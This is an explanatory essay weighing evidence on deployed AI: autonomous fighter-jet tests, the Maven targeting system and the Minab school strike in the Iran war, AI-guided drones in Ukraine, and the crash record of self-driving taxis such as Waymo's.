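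The tests continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* page. Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A that May as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. The ride was partly publicity, but few officials would take that risk for software they expected to fail. By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

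### Giving the AI real sensor data

The AI kept its information advantage when it moved from the simulator to a real aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reported that flight tests still relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. An agent flying a real jet against a real opponent could therefore have more information about that opponent than the jet's own sensors could have provided.

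In April 2026 the Air Force and Lockheed Martin tested an agent without that help. In an experiment called HAVE HEAT, an infrared pod on the X-62A detected a real T-38 jet trainer, and the agent used the live data to steer towards it. The aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. An infrared sensor picks up heat and, unlike a radar, does not give away its own position. But it does not measure distance directly, so the agent had much less complete information than the simulator had provided in 2020.

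HAVE HEAT answers part of the objection about perfect information by showing that an agent can find and intercept an aircraft using real measurements. However, an intercept is simpler than a dogfight, and a T-38 on a test range is an easier target than an enemy fighter releasing flares. The Air Force plans to add a radar to the X-62A next and test several sensors together.

DARPA and the Air Force have also moved beyond the X-62A, their one specially built aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot hand over control with a switch. The kit works without changes to the jet's core software, so success no longer depends on the X-62A's unusual design. A pilot still monitors the agent from the cockpit. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported a plan to expand these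 tests from single aircraft to several over the following 12 to 24 months.

### Uncrewed aircraft and longer ranges

Modern fighters often shoot at enemies that their pilots cannot see. At these *beyond-visual-range* distances, fast turns and precise gun aim matter less than finding the enemy first, deciding when to launch a missile and coordinating with other aircraft. The AI beat Banger with skills that cover little of this, so Cummings's call for tougher tests has some merit.

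The Air Force's main effort in this area is the *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, or CCA, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters and takes direction from their pilots. Two models are going into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. Their prototypes are called the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44. Several companies supply software to fly them, including Shield AI, whose agents were among those that flew the X-62A in 2022.

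Shield AI's Hivemind software progressed through tests on other aircraft. In June 2025 an MQ-20 drone under its control made a simulated air-to-air kill, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). The US Navy ran a related test with BQM-177A target drones, which NAVAIR (2026), its air systems command, described in January. A virtual F/A-18 led the mission and sent the drones to defend patrol areas, and the drones responded on their own when simulated enemies approached. The Navy called this its first fully autonomous mission beyond the visual range of the remote operator. The range here is the drones' distance from the person supervising them, not from the enemy.

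D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A, a CCA prototype, in flight for the first time in early October 2026. On 26 October, Hivemind flew several CCA prototypes together in formation. Comoglio (2026) attributes the date to Shield AI in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. The aircraft also carried out beyond-visual-range tactics against air threats, which Stassis (2026) called a first for CCAs in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

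This answers much of the complaint that the original task was too easy, because coordinating several uncrewed jets at long range is harder than winning a one-on-one gunfight with perfect information. But carrying out a tactic shows only that the software can fly it, not that the tactic would work against an enemy trying to make it fail.

### Which objections remain

Since 2020, engineers have replaced simulated parts of the fight with real ones, a few at a time.

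| Test | Real | Simulated or absent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight final, August 2020 | Human opponent | Aircraft, sensors, weapons |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Aircraft | Opponents, weapons |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023–24 | Aircraft, human opponent | Much of the sensor data, weapons |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Aircraft, infrared sensor, target | Weapons |
| YFQ-44A missile test, 2026 | Aircraft, missile | Target |

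No AI in these tests found a resisting opponent with its own sensors and then fired a real weapon. That is reasonable, because firing at a crewed F-16 could kill the pilot. But it means these skills were tested separately, and a system can pass each test and still fail when it has to do everything at once.

The missile test, for instance, addresses only part of the weapons objection. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Earlier trials had checked that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. Together, these tests show that the uncrewed jet can carry and launch a missile on command, but not that an AI pilot acting alone could choose the right target and the right moment to fire.

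Industry has produced some early evidence on jamming. In July 2026 the defence company L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test with Shield AI in which uncrewed aircraft detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention. The test took place on a live range, five months after a simulated version. But this was a first flight, described by the companies selling the equipment, and a wartime enemy would keep changing its jamming to defeat whatever had worked against it the day before.

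Deception may be the hardest problem. A fighter agent trained by methods similar to those used for the Go program KataGo could have the same kind of hidden weakness. Researchers needed a copy of KataGo to find its weakness, and an enemy might get a copy of a fighter's software by recovering a crashed drone. Five fights gave Banger almost no time to look for weaknesses, but the pilot lasted longest in the last one, after a change of tactics, which suggests that more practice might have exposed some. In a better test, expert pilots would practise against an agent for months, and the organisers would publish how often the pilots won.

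DARPA also considers these questions open. James Valpiani, who managed its work on AI air combat until July 2026, said in the F-16 announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of war and how far people could trust it. His remark is more credible because he was promoting the technology.

### Who was right about timing

The defence secretary's forecast came true with some months to spare, when AI flew against human pilots in real F-16s in 2023. The same forecast about combat would have been badly wrong. In November 2026, more than six years after the contest, the AI-flown fighters in these American programmes were still in testing, although militaries were already using AI in war for other jobs, such as choosing targets.

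The optimists were therefore right that the method would transfer to real aircraft, and it did so faster than the programme had planned. The Air Force is building uncrewed jets that work with human pilots, which fits McCulloh's interest in pairing machines with people. Cummings was right that the win did not show readiness for war and that much harder tests were needed, but "theater" was too dismissive of a contest that led to real flights within 28 months. Shanahan was also right to welcome the research and warn against hype, although such general advice was unlikely to prove wrong.

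Production has begun, but the Air Force still describes the aircraft as "semi-autonomous". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* sets out plans to buy more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all. The Air Force expects to choose the main supplier of their autonomy software by summer 2027. On that schedule, deployment will lag the AlphaDogfight Trials by at least seven years and could easily lag by ten. Even then, the aircraft will fly under a human pilot's direction.

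Military crews have begun to try the aircraft for themselves. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes an April 2026 exercise with the YFQ-44A in which airmen from an experimental operations unit worked alongside test engineers. In September, Trevithick's *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (2026) reported that CCAs were due to join Emerald Flag, a large exercise. Crews' opinions also affect how much software suppliers are paid, because the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a supplier's product meets the crews' needs. Whether it pays in full will be better evidence of deployed capability than another first flight.

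## AI targeting and drones in war

American forces were already using AI to help choose real targets while AI fighter pilots were still flying mock dogfights. Such a system is hard to check in war because the enemy hides, plants decoys and jams radio links. In an exercise the organisers know which vehicle is a tank, but after a real strike the side that fired may never learn what it hit, or may have reasons not to disclose it.

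### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI. Google worked on it first but decided in 2018, after employees protested, not to renew its contract. The data-analysis company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, the version now in use.

Maven collects images and other data from satellites, drones and other sensors, and its computer vision software highlights possible military targets. According to Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, analysts then review the highlighted images, a request to strike goes up the chain of command, a unit fires if commanders approve, and analysts record the damage in the same program. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Language models such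 as Anthropic's Claude have scanned and summarised documents for Maven.

Spotting a tank in a photograph depends mostly on the vision software, while judging whether a building on an old target list is still a military site depends mostly on whether somebody has kept the records up to date. The published test results cover the first task and the speed of the whole process.

### What the exercises measured

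The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which started with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders then hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting each target chosen or dismissed. If 20 people shared that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

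Probasco's account relies heavily on interviews with people who built or used the system, and its comparison with Iraq is about efficiency. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell to 30% or less in snow. Soldiers also told Probasco's team that an algorithm's performance dropped when the weather changed. Developers worked with the corps in 90-day cycles, so they could improve the algorithm quickly once the soldiers had noticed the drop.

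An algorithm that finds 60% of tanks can still be valuable if it searches images that analysts would not have had time to open. But a detection rate does not measure how often the software marks a tractor as a tank, which matters more to the people nearby. Snow is an easy distribution shift to handle because everyone can see it and it does not change in response to the software. An enemy who learns which features the software uses to identify targets can change how those targets appear in the images.

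Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave the Americans their first chance to try Maven in a war between two conventional armies. They fed it data ranging from satellite images to Russian soldiers' Instagram posts. "At the end of the day, this became our laboratory," Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, then the corps's commander, told The New York Times, according to Nordot. Unlike in a laboratory, however, the testers could not set the conditions or the correct answers in advance.

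### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official said the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000.

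Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). At that rate, planning each strike takes about 14 seconds.

These numbers come from the system's maker and its customer, but the pace of the campaign strongly suggests that the speed seen in exercises carried over to war. The numbers don't show how accurate the system was, because neither Stanley nor Sankar said what share of the 13,000 targets were what the planners believed they were.

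Sankar also rejected the idea that AI was picking the targets, which is compatible with what other officials said if "picking" means making the final choice. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Many of the sites were fixed ones that American analysts had listed over decades, so a planner with 14 seconds per strike was not vetting each from scratch, and the quality of this fast stage was limited by the quality of the earlier analysis.

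### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

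The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), analysed satellite images and found that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw it.

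In the first weeks, most official sources blamed people and old data. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources suggested that AI might have prevented the strike, since a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, who had warned against overhyping the 2020 dogfight, told Albergotti there was a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

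Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that something like this had happened. In Torpey's summary of their account, the Minab site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. The officials also blamed bad intelligence and outdated imagery.

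A mistaken belief of this kind can do more damage than a weak algorithm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers miss one bad target in ten and a software check also misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one bad target in a hundred gets past both. If the reviewers stop looking because they trust the software, one in ten gets through. If they stop looking and the software has no such check, every bad target gets through, which is closest to what the officials described.

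A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly already caught some anomalies. The new features suggest that such a check was feasible and that nobody had built it in before the war, though they don't prove that the old software malfunctioned.

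Claude's part is even less clear. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). In October the retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a human had made the final call (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). They are probably right, but a person can make the final decision based on a recommendation that nobody checked.

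The Pentagon has evidence that could settle some of this but has not released it. According to KEYT, investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it. Without the Pentagon's findings, everything publicly known about Maven's role comes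 from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame, and from a company defending its product.

### Drones in Ukraine

The narrower question for small attack drones in Ukraine is whether they hit their targets. The pilot of a *first-person-view* drone steers by watching live video from its camera. Jamming can cut the radio link, often in the last stretch of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. With automatic *terminal guidance*, the pilot selects a target on the screen and software keeps the drone heading towards it even if the link fails.

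The claimed gains from AI guidance are large. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence technology programme, told Reuters in July 2024 that most units hit with 30% to 50% of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10%. The rates were falling as jamming spread, and he predicted about 80% for drones guided by AI. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, gave similar figures in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), with success rising from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At a success rate of *p*, a unit needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, so that improvement would cut the average from 5–10 drones per hit to fewer than two.

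Makarchuk's 80% was a forecast by someone whose job was to promote the technology. Bondar's range describes drones that keep working without a stable link, and it does not come from a controlled comparison. Pilots may save the guided drones for clear weather and visible targets, which would raise the rate regardless of how much the software helped. A rate per launch will also be lower than a rate per target selected, because many drones fail before the pilot finds a target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60% to 80% of drones of this type in general never reached their targets.

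The benefit of automatic guidance also changes as the armies adapt to each other, so a hit rate from one season is weak evidence about the next. Jamming lowered the hit rate of ordinary drones, which made automatic guidance look better by comparison. Both armies then began flying piloted drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and automatic guidance lost some of its advantage wherever a cable was practical. Smoke, nets and decoys work against the camera or the drone itself, so software that copes well with jamming may not help against them.

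A drone's software matters most when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, but the pilot also loses the video that should make the strike easy to check. Unless a second drone is watching, nobody may know whether the first one hit a vehicle, a decoy or an empty field.

### Data, operator or model

A Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). When people and software act together, it is hard to tell which of them failed, a difficulty called the *attribution problem*.

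One way to analyse the Minab strike is to ask whether it would still have happened if one part of the process had been corrected. With an up-to-date database, the school would not have been on the list. A reviewer who had searched for the site online would probably have removed it. Software that compared the record with recent images might have flagged the error. Any one of these changes could have prevented the strike. A sceptic can therefore cite true facts in calling Minab a failure of AI targeting, and so can an optimist in calling it a human failure that better AI would prevent.

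Credit for successful strikes is just as hard to divide between the software and people. Stanley says Maven helped strike 13,000 targets, but analysts had spent decades compiling lists of fixed sites before the software ranked any of them. If the outdated entry for Minab counts as a human error, people should also get credit for the accurate entries.

Torpey describes a separate episode in which a chatbot gave a special operations analyst false information that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. That error came from the model, although people still had to believe it. The failure at Minab is harder to trace, and outsiders would need several kinds of record to do so.

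| Explanation | Records needed | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The site's database entry, its review dates and the 2019 note | Nothing that Maven or the reviewers could see contradicted the entry |
| Operator | Logs of what reviewers opened and how long they spent | Reviewers had recent images available and did not open them |
| Model | Maven's inputs, outputs and software versions that day | Maven had contradictory information and recommended the site without a warning |

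Investigators could also rerun the saved data through the same version of the software, first unchanged and then with the entry corrected. That requires keeping the old version. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with other companies' models, so investigators could not answer the question about February by testing Maven as it runs today.

Investigators could misread even complete logs, because a reviewer who spent 14 seconds on a target may have been careless or may have had 999 others to approve. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening assault left less time for extra checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the launch. Commanders and officials made those choices, and neither the reviewers' logs nor Maven's would show why,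 so investigators would also need the orders and staffing records.

None of these records would show whether AI targeting makes such mistakes more or less common. Albergotti compares AI targeting to self-driving cars, which can have fewer fatal accidents overall even though single crashes dominate the news. The comparison may be apt, but he gives no error rates for strikes planned with and without Maven. To get them, independent reviewers would have to take a random sample of the 13,000 targets, determine what each site actually was, and do the same for an earlier campaign. They would also have to compare the total number of wrongful strikes in each campaign, because a system that halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes produces 50 percent more wrongful strikes.

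## Self-driving cars

Outsiders can compare the error rate of driverless cars with that of human drivers, which they can't do for AI targeting. Police record serious crashes, American regulators require companies to report those involving driverless cars, and people drive the same streets every day. But measuring a useful error rate takes millions of miles of driving, and experts argued for more than a decade from much less data.

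### From a closed course to a deadline

In November 2007 DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, at a former air base in Victorville, California. Of the 89 teams that applied, DARPA invited 35 to a qualifying event, and 11 reached the final. Their vehicles had to merge, pass, park and cross intersections among human-driven cars and other robots. Six finished, according to DARPA. Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon University, won. Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge* reported that Boss averaged 14 miles per hour over about 55 miles while following California's traffic laws.

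William "Red" Whittaker, who led the winning team in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, told Electronic Design that "once the perception of what's possible changes, it never goes back". The Stanford Racing Team, which came second, agreed that robots could now drive in traffic but wrote that "much more research and development is needed". Both were right. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, but Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* reports that the robots still caused traffic jams, two of them collided, and a robot truck nearly drove into a building.

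Google hired engineers from both teams and started its own project in 2009. In September 2012, California's governor came to Google to sign a law on testing driverless cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012), which meant 2017 at the latest.

Google's evidence was its report that a dozen cars had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident (MPR News, *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*, 2012). American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). At that rate, drivers would average 0.57 crashes in 300,000 miles, and the chance of having none would be e^(−0.57), or about 57%. An ordinary driver would therefore probably have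 matched the record of Google's cars, which had engineers ready to take over.

Brin was more cautious about reliability than about dates. The fleet drove about 50,000 miles between safety-critical interventions by its human drivers, which he called "not good enough". Because the software also required the driver to take control in construction zones, the figure excluded driving there, which would cause problems for the cars in 2026.

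Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Brin's forecast was therefore about three years too early, which was better than most. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks judged that none had come true, even late. That is a very poor record, even though Brooks judges strictly and executives who need investors have a reason to name early dates.

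Elon Musk's company Tesla sold software based on such a forecast. According to Brooks, many buyers paid for it because they expected their own cars to be able to work as driverless taxis soon. In 2024 Musk announced that the taxi service would use specially built vehicles instead. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. That October Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he promised only to double the fleet. He had also named six more cities for 2025, but Brooks found the service operating in none of them when the year ended.

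### A poor measure of progress

While their cars still carried safety drivers, developers needed a way to show that the software was improving, and many people settled on *miles per disengagement*, the distance driven divided by the number of disengagements. A disengagement happens when the software gives up control or the safety driver takes it. Brin's 50,000 miles was an early version of this measure. California required companies that tested on its roads to report their disengagements every year, which made the companies easy to rank.

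The rankings meant little because a company could raise its score without changing its software, by driving more on quiet, familiar roads. Careful safety drivers also lowered the score, because they took over at the first sign of trouble and so recorded more disengagements than drivers who waited. Brin tried to avoid this by counting only safety-critical interventions, but deciding which ones are critical requires judging what the car would have done if left alone. Kalra and Paddock note that the developers make this judgement themselves, afterwards.

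The measure also stops working when there is no safety driver. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so when it stops and needs instructions from a remote worker, the figure may not include that help.

### Rare cases and the miles needed to find them

Missy Cummings, who later dismissed the simulated dogfight as theatre, told a US Senate committee in March 2016 that self-driving cars were not ready for widespread use. She said they could not handle, for example, bad weather or a police officer directing traffic by hand.

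She argued that rare cases add up even though each is uncommon. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. It would then meet an odd situation every 1,000 miles. A fleet with Google's 300,000 miles would have had about 300 such encounters, covering at most 3% of the kinds. A fleet with 271 million miles, Waymo's total in June 2026, would have met each kind about 27 times. More driving therefore helps a great deal, but some even rarer situations will always remain unmet.

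Brooks wrote about these "edge cases" in 2017, and in November 2025 he encountered one outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load from a truck on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed up. It tried twice more before turning round, probably on instructions from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt, but Brooks thought the car had not detected the delivery driver at all and could have caused an injury. Although this is one bystander's interpretation, a developer would struggle to list this sort of situation in advance.

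Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars would have to drive to prove themselves in spite of such cases. Let *r* be the number of deaths per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. To have 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than *r*, one needs a record that cars with that rate would achieve only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives

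*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*.

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *n* is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

That is the most favourable case. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Passing the test shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one. The same comparison for injuries takes 161 million miles, because injuries are far more common.

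The website Driverless Future objected that RAND's calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and got 291 million miles instead of 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that estimates like RAND's assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That criticism does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula. It also matters little for RAND's estimates in the billions of miles, because cars driven that far would have had dozens of fatal accidents.

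*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's post to a mailing list, raises a more important objection. Developers who put a car on the road have evidence from simulation, engineering checks and closed tracks as well as the miles it has driven without an accident, so the sensible question is how much those miles add to the other evidence. Kalra and Paddock agreed that developers need other methods, and they expected some uncertainty to remain until the cars were in public use. If they were right, no demonstration, however well interpreted, could have settled the dispute about safety in 2012 or 2016.

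### What counts as driverless

Developers can design a self-driving car to work only under certain conditions, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are called its *operational design domain*. On the industry's scale of automation, a Level 4 car needs no human to take over within its domain, and a Level 5 car has no such limits. According to Brooks, nobody claimed to have reached Level 5 at the start of 2026.

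The domain lets a company begin with easy conditions and add harder ones. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, at first stopped its San Francisco cars at any hint of fog. Waymo did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025.

Unusual situations still arise inside the domain, and the car then requests *remote assistance*. It sends images to a worker, who answers a question or gives an instruction, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. The worker does not steer. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) describes two other groups who support Waymo's service: agents passengers can call, and gig workers who go out to fix small problems, such as a door a passenger left open. Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help. Brooks says they ask every few miles but gives no source.

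A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness in this arrangement. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm this. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A staff large enough for an ordinary day may be far too small when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, which means the software makes more of these decisions without confirmation from staff.

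How one scores the best-known sceptical forecasts also depends on remote assistance. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) put dates on his doubts about how quickly demonstrations lead to adoption. Most of the dates are the earliest year he thought something could happen.

| Forecast from January 2018 | Date | Brooks's later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Cruise's 2023 service did not count, because remote staff intervened |
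| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct, even if remotely assisted cars count |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere | Not before 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this, but has humans in the loop |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | First date safe, second "in grave danger" |

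A "not before" forecast is wrong only if something arrives early, so a pessimist who makes many of them will usually score well. Events have really tested only the 2032 forecast. In January 2025, Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years ahead of his date, but he did not mark himself wrong. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but differ from what companies promised.

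Brooks has a case, because the companies promised cars that needed no human help, and paying remote staff reduces the saving from having no driver. He also found that Waymo rarely dropped him right at his house, which falls short of "anywhere". But for someone judging deployed capability, the help is part of the system, and most people wanted to know about a taxi that carries passengers across San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Brooks has since moved towards this view, and in mid-2026 he decided to count remotely assisted cars towards the 50 cities because "the world has changed out from under me". Under that rule, his 2032 forecast holds only because of where the cars drop passengers off.

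He will probably be right about the 50 cities. He expected Waymo to reach ten in 2026, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that it was in 15 in November. Waymo would still have to more than triple that number in 2027 to prove him wrong.

### The record on city streets

Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian tens of feet after a human driver had hit the person. Cruise was not fully open about what happened, according to Brooks. General Motors suspended the service late that year and shut it down in December 2024.

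Cruise's failure is stronger evidence about Cruise than about whether the method works, because Waymo kept expanding. By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Many people prematurely took Cruise's failure as a verdict on the technology. A Los Angeles Times column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), described sceptics as "ultimately validated" once the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets.

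The first strong evidence on serious crashes came from a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports. For the human rate, they divided police-recorded crashes by miles driven, using only the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas. They compared the rates of crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury.

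Waymo's rate was lower on all three measures. The largest reduction was at intersections, where its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had 58) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Chance cannot explain gaps this wide. Even if human drivers would have had only 15 serious crashes, 3 would still be clearly fewer. A critic therefore has to show that the comparison is unfair, and could start with the figures for each city.

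| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies little between cities, while the benchmark rate for human drivers more than triples from Phoenix to San Francisco. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on how Waymo estimates the human rate. Waymo adjusts each city's human rate to match the districts where its cars drive most, which is reasonable because busy streets have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury comparison does not use the correction.

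Most of the data come from Waymo, which supplies the mileage and reports its own crashes. Hiding a serious crash would be risky, since federal regulators can investigate and other people at the scene can complain. But the count may still miss some recent serious crashes, because Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious and marks the severity as unknown when it cannot get a report in time.

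The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, according to Kalra and Paddock, so a self-driving car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than a sober, attentive one. The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, but a careful driver choosing between a Waymo and their own car needs to know how the Waymo compares with careful drivers.

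Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another problem with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The average would understate how safe the cars are now if every update were an improvement, but an update can also introduce a fault, which an average over so many miles would be slow to reveal. Separate rates for each major version would help, though each would be based on fewer miles.

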